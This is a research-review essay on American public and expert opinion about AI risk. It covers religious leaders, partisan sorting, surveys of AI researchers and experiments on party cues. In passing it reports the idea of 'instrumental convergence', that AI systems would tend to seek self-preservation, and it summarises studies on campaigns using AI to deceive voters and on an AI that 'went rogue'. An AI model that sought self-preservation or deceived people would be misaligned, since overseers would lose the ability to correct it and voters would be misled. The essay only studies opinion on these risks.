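Some evangelical leaders have been more direct about loss of control. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who had both advised Trump, wrote to him in support of American leadership in AI but warned against building autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, had passed a resolution in 2023 urging governments and companies to develop and regulate AI with great care.

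Other Christians see the warnings as a danger. Peter Thiel, a technology investor and early backer of both Trump and Vance, gave private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025 on the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy. He suggested that the Antichrist could gain power by promising to protect people from threats like AI. Thiel holds no church office, but his argument gives religious conservatives a reason to distrust people who warn about AI.

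The administration's reaction to the encyclical was mixed, so Catholic Republicans heard no single party line on it. Beecher Local's *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026) reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum dismissed the Pope's warnings as "editorializing", while Vance, who is Catholic, said that from what he had read the encyclical "sounds very profound".

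### Have followers changed their minds?

No published poll seems to have compared believers' views of AI before and after these statements. ACS Technologies' *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) argues that many Catholics already shared Leo's belief that AI should serve people rather than replace them. The survey took place in March 2026, two months before the encyclical, and the company sells software to churches. Most voters also agreed with Leo's words on AI when Toscano and Stone and YouGov (2026) quoted them without naming him, but this does not show that the words changed anyone's mind.

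National polls are too coarse to detect an effect of the encyclical on Catholics. About one adult in five is Catholic, so if the encyclical had made 10% of Catholics newly concerned about AI, the national share of concerned adults would have risen by only 2 points. McClain and Park found a 2-point rise between June 2025 and June 2026, but other AI news that year could easily explain it.

Clergy don't seem to have passed on all of their concern about AI to their congregations. Barna Group surveyed 442 Protestant pastors in December 2025, and 72% called AI a threat, 15 points more than in its survey of practising Christians the month before. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, since practising Christians include Catholics, but the gap should have been smaller if congregations simply adopted their pastors' views.

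The Pope may have had more influence on politicians. Flores (2026) reports in *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* that Catholic policy experts think the encyclical is shaping discussions in Congress and could help bring about rules on children's online safety and protections for workers. Those experts have an interest in the encyclical's success, and both ideas had support in Congress before it came out.

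### Catholics, the Pope and Trump

Catholics' opinions of Pope Leo have begun to sort by party. *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (Smith, 2026), which counts people who lean towards a party with that party, reports that the share of Catholic Republicans with an unfavourable view of him rose from 6% to 22% between August 2025 and June 2026. Among Catholic Democrats, it rose from 2% to 5%. The partisan gap therefore grew from 4 points to 17. The June survey included 1,848 Catholics, so that change is too large to be sampling error.

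AI is unlikely to have caused the change. Pew began its interviews only a day after the encyclical came out, and Leo and Trump had already clashed in April over the war in Iran. In a YouGov (2026) poll that month, 66% of Republicans agreed more with Trump and Vance about the war and 10% agreed more with the Pope. Catholics overall preferred the Pope's view by 42% to 31%. If Trump attacked the Pope over AI too, many Catholic Republicans might side with the president again. But a war their own president is fighting is a hard test of loyalty to a pope, and 72% of Catholic Republicans still viewed Leo favourably in June.

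Catholics who dislike Pope Leo also differ from those who like him on other political subjects. PRRI, a research institute that studies religion and politics, found in *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics* that 63% of Catholics who disliked him supported racial pluralism, compared with 76% of those who liked him. The more people associate warnings about AI with Leo personally, the more their reactions may follow these divisions.

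For now, religion seems to cut across party lines on AI, but only weakly. Religious conservatives have some reasons to worry about AI that their party's leaders don't share, and evangelical allies of Trump have made it acceptable for them to do so. This is most likely to slow partisan sorting on children's chatbots and on machines that replace human relationships, because religious Republicans can agree with secular Democrats on these issues without defying the president on much else. There is little evidence that religion has the same effect on beliefs about loss of control or extinction. No one has shown that the quarrel between Trump and the Pope has made Republicans less worried about AI, though it has given some of them a reason to discount the Pope, who is one of AI's best-known critics.

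## Technology use, profession and the camps among AI experts

In May 2024, Americans' worry about AI differed more by whether they had used it than by party. Palm and colleagues accounted for party, sex, education, religiosity and general outlook on technology. On a seven-point scale of worry, people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower than those who hadn't, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 0.04 points. On a seven-point scale of support for developing AI further, users scored 0.86 points higher than non-users, and the parties differed by 0.03 points. Better-educated people were also slightly more supportive, but they were not clearly less worried.

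General attitudes to technology mattered more than use. People who were most confident that science can overcome almost any problem scored about 1 point lower on worry than people who thought science mostly replaces old problems with new ones. The gap was larger, about 1.3 points, between people who strongly agreed and strongly disagreed that scientists should understand every possible problem before releasing more AI applications, but that statement is already about AI, so its link to worry about AI is unsurprising. The question about science doesn't have this flaw, and its result fits the finding by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues that people who distrust technology are less willing to see AI used.

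Party probably matters more than AI use now. In 2026 Democrats were more than 20 points more likely than Republicans to say they were very concerned about AI or that it was developing too fast. The best experiment on AI use found a much smaller effect.

### Does using AI make people less worried?

People who use AI may be calmer about it because experience reassures them, or because anxious people avoid it. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) tested this in July 2023 on 1,041 working-age British adults. About half, chosen at random, were told to use ChatGPT for three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute, and the rest were told to do the same tasks without it. Everyone then answered questions about AI.

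The people who had used ChatGPT were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. They were just as likely as the others to expect to lose their own job to technology. So use does reassure people, at least for a while. But everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, which left out the people most determined to avoid AI, and they answered the questions in the same session as the tasks. Many of their opinions were probably not very firm, since help with an email is an odd reason to change one's mind about a threat to humanity.

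If the effect lasted, worry should have fallen as chatbots spread. In Pew's surveys, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in both August 2023 and June 2026. Bad news about AI may have cancelled out the reassurance, or the reassurance may wear off within days.

There is less evidence that fear keeps people from using AI. In King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, 28% of the British public agreed that AI was good for the country, but 43% expected to use it in future and 26% did not. Many people evidently plan to use AI without being convinced that it benefits the country. University students were far more positive, with 47% saying AI was good for the country. But men and women differed even among these young, educated people. 58% of male students and 38% of female students said it was good, a gap about as wide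 as the one between students and the public.

Differences in AI use can't explain why Democrats are now more worried than Republicans. Bloom and Makridis (2026) report in *The Politics of AI* that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. Even if frequent use lowered worry by 10 points, the top of the British range, a 5-point difference in use would make Democrats about half a point less worried than Republicans. The difference in use also seems to have little to do with politics. It was not statistically significant among people with the same education, and Republicans used AI slightly more than Democrats in the same occupation and industry.

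Occupation might explain some of the 14-point partisan gap that Annenberg found in worry about losing work to AI, because Democrats tend to work in jobs that AI can do better. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the gap remains among people doing the same work. Such fears have other sources too. In Latin America, *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) links them to pessimism about the economy and distrust of government and the courts, though the differences between groups were small.

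### Four views of AI and work

People's expectations of what AI will do to other workers may matter more for politics than their own exposure to it. In November 2023 Borwein, Magistro and colleagues had YouGov ask 6,056 Americans and Canadians whether AI would help workers or replace them, and what it would do to wages, hiring and prices. They describe the results in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a version of which appeared in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 2026. They used latent class analysis, which groups people by the pattern of their answers, without using traits such as age or party.

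Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, names the four groups that emerged:

- Complementers think AI will make workers more capable. They tend to favour policies that help people adapt, such as retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job.
- Substituters think AI will replace workers. They are more likely to want taxes on automation, limits on immigration and heavy regulation of AI.
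- Skeptics doubt that AI will have the effects that others promise, according to Magistro. Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes them as people without decisive views.
- Uncertains don't know what to expect.

Borwein and colleagues conclude that these beliefs already divided voters along party lines in late 2023, when Republicans were still the party more worried about AI in daily life. Any match between party and belief may have weakened or reversed since then. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues also found that people preferred AI to moving jobs abroad, and that this preference was especially strong among Democrats.

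The Substituters' preferences include policies associated with each party. Taxes on automation usually appeal more to Democrats and limits on immigration more to Republicans, so a politician from either party could court these voters. Northeastern University reports that retraining, by far the most popular response to job losses from AI in the team's survey, had support across party lines.

*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) suggests that voters tend to take their views of AI from their party's leaders. A single survey can't show that, since people might equally choose a party that shares their view of big business. Magistro plans to survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months, which should help. But with about 670 people per party in each wave, a change in the partisan gap of less than 7 or 8 points would be hard to distinguish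 from noise.

Politicians may see AI differently from the people they represent. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly expected AI to help workers, while the constituents mostly expected it to replace them. Differences in the make-up of the two groups did not explain the gap. A politician who campaigned against AI, whatever their own view, would therefore find voters ready to listen.

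### What AI researchers think

AI researchers are much more hopeful than the public about the benefits of AI, but they worry about many of the same harms. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers around the world in summer 2024. They reused questions that official statisticians had asked the British public a year earlier. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. When they picked possible harms from a list, both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime in the top three.

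The 19-point difference on whether risks outweigh benefits is about as large as the widest partisan gaps in the United States in 2026. It doesn't show that expertise makes people hopeful about AI, because someone who thinks AI will do more harm than good is unlikely to spend a career building it. About 5% of the researchers invited completed the survey, so those with strong opinions could be overrepresented.

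O'Donovan and colleagues also asked what one thing about AI worried the researchers most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. The team takes this as a sign that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. The 3% figure is a little misleading, because the team counted worries about "alignment and control", another 4%, separately. The question also covered only each researcher's greatest worry, and someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of human extinction could still worry more about fraud, which is certain to happen.

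*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023. Among the 1,321 who were asked about and estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part because many of the questions assumed a doomer's perspective. If other sceptics refused for the same reason, the results overstate researchers' fears.

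Such numbers depend heavily on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on a very similar question. The researchers' estimates are also getting old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a repeat of the survey in 2024, but Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, was still using the 2023 answers as a benchmark this November. AI has improved greatly since 2023, and researchers may well have changed their minds.

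AI scientists are also more likely than the public to see both high risks and high benefits in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists held this view, compared with 21% of the public. They also cite a Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation.

Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Axios gave no percentages, so these employees could be a small share of the staff. Their pay depends on selling such models, so self-interest is a poor explanation for their doubts.

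### Camps among the experts

Experts who write about AI risk often sort each other into camps. One worries most about catastrophe, another about harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, and a third wants AI developed quickly. The dispute between the first two camps became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. More than 30,000 people signed it, but other researchers who were also trying to make AI less harmful criticized the letter for distracting attention from existing problems.

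*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) sets out the grievances on each side of that quarrel. Researchers focused on present harms complain that the other side is a narrow group of well-off white men who have taken over the conversation and much of the money. Those worried about catastrophe complain that critics insult them instead of arguing, and dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect". The two sides have a real disagreement about whether anyone is likely to build AI that humans can't control. They also come from different academic fields and tend to have different moral priorities. Yet both distrust AI companies and support many of the same rules, and plenty of researchers fit neither description.

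This counts as sorting only if opinions match a group defined by something other than those opinions. A camp defined by its opinions matches them by definition, so profession is a better test. Field (2025) compared 111 experts by the kind of work they do in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

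| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Very advanced AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

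Safety researchers answer differently from academics and people in industry, whose answers are similar. Field also asked how fast to build AI that does science better than the best human scientists. About a third of the industry group and a quarter of the academics chose "as fast as possible", but none of the safety researchers did. But the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. People also become safety researchers because they are worried about AI, so here too the belief may have come before the profession.

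Field found that experts' answers clustered into two outlooks. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others as an agent that people might not be able to control. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field suggests explaining these concepts better, which might help, but worried people have more reason to read about safety, just as people who like AI have more reason to use it.

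The experts don't divide very neatly into clusters. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both, whereas someone defending a camp would be expected to agree with only one.

### What the camps disagree about

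If the camps disagreed mainly about values, more evidence about AI would do little to bring them together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in Lex Fridman podcast interviews from April 2018 to March 2026. They used three language models to break each guest's argument into five kinds of premise: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, values and definitions. The models then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' to find root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

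The table shows each kind's share of the root disagreements and, for comparison, its share of all premises in the arguments. Definitions make up the rest.

| Kind of premise | Existential risk: disagreements (%) | Existential risk: premises (%) | Jobs: disagreements (%) | Jobs: premises (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40 | 29 | 38 | 29 |
| Forecasts | 26 | 11 | 48 | 19 |
| Current facts | 19 | 39 | 8 | 34 |
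| Values | 11 | 17 | 7 | 16 |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk are over causal claims and forecasts. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, thinks the chance of a catastrophe is close to zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few such arguments to be sure.

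A single host chose the podcast's guests, so they are not a fair sample of experts. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This is good evidence that the extraction worked, but weaker evidence that the models labelled the disagreements correctly. For example, a dispute over whether a risk is "manageable" could be about what will happen or about how much risk each speaker will accept.

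The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion by a very different method. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it had 22 people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration. The worried participants were all experts in the field and gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records at predicting world events, gave a median of 0.12%.

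Neither side moved much towards the other. Participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but they expected one of the best candidates to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 point. The two sides were much closer on long-term risk. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including very large falls in population or wellbeing. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon things could go badly wrong.

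### Why stated reasons can't rule out loyalty

Koçak and colleagues note that they studied the reasons people gave for their views, which may differ from why they hold them. In the climate debate, for example, party predicts very well whether a person thinks humans are warming the planet and how bad they expect it to get. But Democrats and Republicans also argue about these causes and forecasts, so someone analysing their arguments could easily conclude that the dispute had little to do with values.

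Suppose two graduates who are equally uncertain about AI risk take jobs at different laboratories. Everyone at the first expects AI to escape human control, and everyone at the second thinks that is science fiction. A year later, each graduate sincerely holds their colleagues' views and can defend them with detailed forecasts. An interviewer would hear a disagreement about the future of AI, but could not tell from the interview that each graduate would have argued the opposite at the other laboratory.

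Group loyalty could even produce the pattern that Koçak and colleagues found. An expert who gets a current fact wrong may be corrected the same day, but no one can yet check a forecast about superintelligence. Experts can therefore most safely side with their colleagues on forecasts and causal claims, which is where the disagreements are concentrated. The lack of movement in the adversarial collaboration is equally ambiguous. The participants may have been loyal to their side, or their starting beliefs and the kinds of evidence they trusted may have differed too much for a few months of discussion to close the gap.

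Some evidence does count against simple loyalty. The sceptics in the collaboration had no need to concede a 30% chance of disaster over a thousand years, and the employees Axios describes are questioning their own companies' products. But those employees may also be agreeing with their immediate colleagues. A better test would show experts the same argument under different names, some from their own camp and some from a rival one, and see whether they judge it differently. Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes now based on forecasts could become conflicts of identity. Repeating the test every year or two would show whether that was happening.

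## Experiments on party cues and opinion about AI

Opinion about AI has shifted along party lines since 2023, but polls can't show whether party leaders caused the shift. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of Germans and Americans, supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats favoured four ways of moderating what AI systems produce more than other voters did. The paper's explanation is that politicians in those parties express the same views and help shape public attitudes. But people may also choose a party because it shares their view. An experiment avoids this problem by showing a party's position to a randomly chosen group and not to the rest.

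### How strong are party cues?

Many older experiments gave people a short, invented account of a policy and named the party that supported it, and partisans tended to follow their party. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, instead took 70 real news articles about political proposals and made a second version of each without the party cues. In experiments on representative samples totalling 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinions of the proposals. Real articles contain more information about the policy than invented summaries and are often vaguer about where the parties stand, so readers need the cues less and are less likely to notice them.

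Skytte measured what one more party cue adds to all the earlier ones. Readers who already knew the parties' positions would have answered much the same whichever version of the article they saw, so the modest effect doesn't mean that party cues matter little. The first few cues could have a larger effect on a new issue, where most people don't know the parties' positions.

Robison (2021), in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, found that artificial party cues clearly affected support for policies, and that alleging outside influence on the party may weaken the effect. The first three experiments, in 2018 and 2019, involved 5,053 Democrats and Republicans, including leaners, from opt-in panels. They read about a plan to hand air traffic control to a private non-profit, or to change the balance between sales and income taxes in a state. One group read the arguments for and against with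 no party named. Another learned that their own party was in favour and the other party was against. A third group also read that lobbyists or donors had influenced their party's position. Knowing the party's position raised support by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the allegation cut that effect roughly in half.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people follow their party to protect their standing in a group, since they should then have dismissed the allegation. It also doesn't quite fit the idea that they follow out of trust, since lobbying by a friendly group should then have reassured them. Instead, Republicans discounted their party's position when companies had influenced it, and Democrats did the same when labour unions had. Robison suggests that people dislike following leaders who seem to be serving themselves, even when they would otherwise like the policy.

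The discount is less certain than the cue effect. In a fourth experiment, in September 2020, the party's position raised support by 12 points on its own and by 10 points with the allegation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All four experiments together give a combined effect of 8 points without the allegation and 4 with it.

The allegation also left part of the cue's influence in place. In the third experiment, people who read the allegation expected almost as much economic benefit from the tax change as people who had read only their party's position. If cues about AI work the same way, a Republican who hears that AI companies paid for the party's policy might stop supporting the policy but still believe what the party said about the risks. Suspicion of lobbyists would then slow sorting on regulation more than on the danger itself.

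Robison's cues were clearer than most that voters have received about AI. The tax experiments put "virtually all" of each party's legislators on opposite sides, while Republican leaders openly disagreed about AI regulation throughout 2025, so a typical real cue about AI would probably have moved opinion by less than 8 points.

### Political messages without a party label

*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes an experiment that comes close to testing cues about AI. In a representative survey of Americans, Mitts and Raviv randomly varied the content of a media message about AI and who delivered it. This makes it possible to separate the effect of an argument from that of the person making it. The messages were about racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs and the social effects of language models,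 but not loss of control. The main outcome was support for regulating AI. The abstract omits the sample size, the results and whether any of the messengers belonged to a party.

A much larger experiment tested arguments about AI without naming a party. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician about how automation and AI would affect the economy. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. A third version combined the two.

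Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to do something about automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer. Reading a few paragraphs from an unknown politician can therefore shift opinion on AI policy, at least during the survey itself.

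The statements did not make people more willing to act. Among people who read no statement, 45% said they would sign one of three petitions about AI on Change.org. That share was about 3 percentage points lower among people who read the optimistic or balanced statement. Only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign. Of the signers, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

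Battiston and colleagues also found that the statements reduced polarization. People who began optimistic about AI changed their views more when they read the pessimistic statement, and people who began pessimistic changed theirs more when they read the optimistic one. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why parties, which look for divisive issues, have given AI little attention. The pattern may be partly due to people who are already very pessimistic having little room to become more so. Opinions could also become less polarized and still sort by party.

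The missing party label probably matters more, because in Zaller's model people reject a message when they notice that it comes from the other side, and readers of these statements couldn't tell. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to arguments about AI before they know which party is making them. Adding a party's name to the same statements would be easy and would show whether readers still moved towards each other.

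### Blaming a party for misusing AI

One experiment attached party names to an AI harm, though the harm was deception in election campaigns rather than a catastrophe. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents from an online panel in June 2024. Roughly a third of each group read that Democratic candidates had used AI to deceive voters, another third read the same about Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then rated the parties and gave their opinion of a statement that powerful AI systems "should be stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being".

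Partisans who read about deception by their own party were more likely than the control group to say that campaigns' use of AI broke the rules of fair politics. But they rated their party no lower than before, which Jungherr and colleagues attribute to loyalty and motivated reasoning.

Party loyalty doesn't explain why people didn't lower their rating of the opposing party after reading about its deception, or why independents didn't lower their rating of either party. A simpler explanation is that by the summer of a presidential election, opinions of both parties were too settled for a short text about AI to change them. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that partisans protected their side.

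Opinions of AI were easier to move. Democrats' support for stopping AI development rose significantly after they read about deception, whichever party had committed it. They seem to have taken the story as information about AI rather than as an attack on one party. In the control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported stopping development, a gap of 11 points with a margin of error of about ±6. The sample wasn't meant to represent the country, but the gap matches other surveys from the period, when Republicans were more worried than Democrats. Repeating the question now would help show whether the parties have switched places on stopping AI development, a fairly extreme measure, as well as on concern about AI in daily life.

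An earlier experiment by the same team, with 1,985 people, did not mention the parties. Among people who read about campaigns using AI to deceive, 38% supported a stop, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. The margin of error on that 9-point difference is also about ±6 points. The effect may be at least as large as that of a typical party cue. This suggests that a vivid example of harm could raise worry in both parties if politicians don't quickly tell people whom to blame.

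Partisanship can also affect opinion of AI even when neither party has taken a position on it. In summer 2024, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (*Ad Machina*, 2025) asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set interest rates in place of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Donald Trump had first appointed the bank's chair, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so they could truthfully link him to either party. People were more willing to hand the decision to AI when they read that a president of the other party had appointed Powell. Support rose by more than 45% among those who changed their belief about which party Powell belonged to because of this information. The average effect across everyone who read it would have been smaller.

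Democrats became the more worried party once a Republican president took office, whereas a strong and general effect should have made them keener on AI. The effect may apply only where AI would replace an official whom people distrust. A Democrat could prefer a machine to a Republican appointee but still fear what AI companies will do under a Republican government.

### Anonymous quotations and hypothetical candidates

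The Institute for Family Studies ran the experiment most directly concerned with American politicians. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people for it, in a national sample and in larger samples from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. They acknowledge that the institute had already publicly warned against preemption several times, but say they tried to word every question neutrally. As evidence, they mention respondents who complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. These complaints are weak evidence of neutrality, because someone who hates AI may think any neutral question favours the industry.

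The survey first showed people five statements about AI without saying who had made them. One came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

| Speaker (not shown) | Gist of the statement | Voters who agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must develop moral judgement as part of their work | 60 |
| Josh Hawley | AI harms working people and puts a rich elite in power | 44 |
| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve life | 38 |
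| David Sacks | The US should cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35 |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation, not a risk to fear | 32 |

Toscano and Stone conclude that careful stewardship, or even condemnation, appeals to voters more than lavish praise. The comparison isn't quite fair, because hardly anyone opposes moral judgement, while Andreessen's statement also called AI possibly the best thing civilization has ever made. Hawley's result is more informative because his statement was harsh and still won 44% agreement.

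Because the survey hid the speakers' names, these figures measure the appeal of the words, not the influence of the speakers. To measure influence, the survey would have had to show the names to a random half of respondents. If Republicans agreed more with Hawley's words when they knew he had said them, and Democrats agreed less, that would show the effect of a party cue. The anonymous results are a useful baseline for such a test, but they can't show by themselves whether a cue would sort opinion.

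The second part of the survey did use party labels. Each person considered one hypothetical candidate for the House in 2026, whose party and position the researchers chose at random. The candidate wanted to make AI companies liable for harms to children, to limit state regulation of AI, or to speed up permits for power plants serving data centers. People said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

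Liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties, particularly with their own party's voters. Republican-aligned voters across the country were fairly neutral about candidates who supported limits on state regulation. But in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, they reacted very negatively to Republican candidates who supported such limits, while Republicans in the most Democratic states favoured them. Toscano and Stone give the sizes of these effects only in charts. They also grouped the states this way after noticing that Republicans in their six chosen states differed from those elsewhere, which makes it more likely that some of the pattern is due to chance.

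The wording of the question is a bigger weakness. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, tested questions that ask people whether a piece of information makes them more or less likely to support a politician. People often reported how much they liked the politician instead of how much the information changed their mind. A loyal Democrat, for example, might say "less likely" about any Republican candidate, despite never having considered voting for one. Such questions often get even the direction of an effect wrong. Graham and Coppock propose asking people instead how they would have felt without the information. A later correction, *Errata*, fixes several small mistakes in the paper and confirms that this alternative gets the direction wrong far less often.

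Loyal Democrats dislike a Republican candidate about equally whatever the candidate's position on AI. Because positions were randomly assigned, comparing them among candidates of the same party cancels out much of that dislike. The comparison can show which positions voters prefer, but not how many would change their vote. Toscano and Stone advise treating reports of vote-switching cautiously. No group saw a candidate with no stated position on AI, so the experiment can rank the three positions but can't measure whether any of them is better than stating none.

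The experiment also tests whether a candidate's position on AI changes voters' opinion of the candidate, whereas studying sorting requires a cue experiment, which tests whether the candidate changes voters' opinion of AI. The two effects are connected, because a politician who expects to lose votes over preemption has a reason not to send the cue. The red-state result suggests that some Republican voters held views on preemption that a party label didn't override, but they might have changed their minds if Trump had explained the policy.

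The survey's closest question to the topic of loss of control was a separate one about fines. Nationally, 69% of voters supported major penalties for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support tended to be higher in the six states, five of which vote reliably Republican. That is consistent with Republicans taking the risk seriously, though voters may support a fine for something they don't expect to happen.

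### What nobody has tested

No published experiment seems to have taken a claim that AI could escape human control or kill everyone, attributed it to a Democrat for some participants and a Republican for others, and measured whether they believed it. That would be the most direct test of whether leaders can sort opinion by party on the gravest risks. A convincing version would name real leaders as well as parties, and include cases where Republicans disagree with one another, since that is what Republican voters have mostly heard. In September 2026, many Republicans still weren't sure where Trump stood, so an experiment could test them before they know their leaders' positions.

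*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), an experiment registered in August, asks people to think about an economic or a cultural group they belong to, then measures their views on AI policy and how they would divide $100 among four organisations. Data collection was due to end on November 1, and the registry lists no results. With 600 to 800 participants, the experiment can reliably detect an average difference between two of its groups only if it is at least about 0.24 standard deviations. The changes in Kahan's geoengineering experiment were smaller, so this one would probably miss similar effects. Differences between people with economic and cultural identities would have to be twice as large for the experiment to detect them.

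The largest gap in this evidence is the effect of repeated cues. All the AI experiments described here measured reactions to a single message, while voters may hear the same message from their party for years. How much repetition matters depends on how quickly the effect of each cue fades. Suppose a cue makes Republicans 3 points less likely to call AI very dangerous, and they hear one every month. If half of the accumulated effect fades before the next cue, the total will level off at 6 points. If nothing fades, it will reach 36 points after a year. A single-message experiment would measure the same 3-point effect in both cases.

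Testing this would mean sending cues to the same people over several months and questioning them again after the cues had stopped. The sample would have to be large because some participants would drop out and news would reach the control group too. It would also have to be large enough to compare people who follow politics closely with people who don't. Many of the latter may first learn their party's position from the experiment itself.

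## Which cues and coalitions would speed or slow sorting

In 2019 Idaho's Republican-controlled legislature voted unanimously to regulate software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Two years later, Colorado passed a law on AI in insurance pricing by a strict party-line vote. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, tries to explain such differences, using a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and the hearings and votes on laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. It identifies four things that can trigger a partisan fight over a new issue: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who turns up to argue, and which policy area the bill falls into.

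### Four triggers in three states

Idaho's bill nearly failed because its supporters first presented it as a response to possible racial bias in the software. Opponents called this worry theoretical, and the bill barely got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement that the software be shown to be free of bias and argued for transparency instead. The final version let the public inspect how the software worked, and nobody voted against it.

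In Illinois, the policy tool affected Republican support for regulating AI in hiring. A 2019 law, which both parties supported, required companies to tell job applicants if AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. In 2021 an amendment required companies that let AI decide who got an in-person interview to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. The amendment contained no penalties, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

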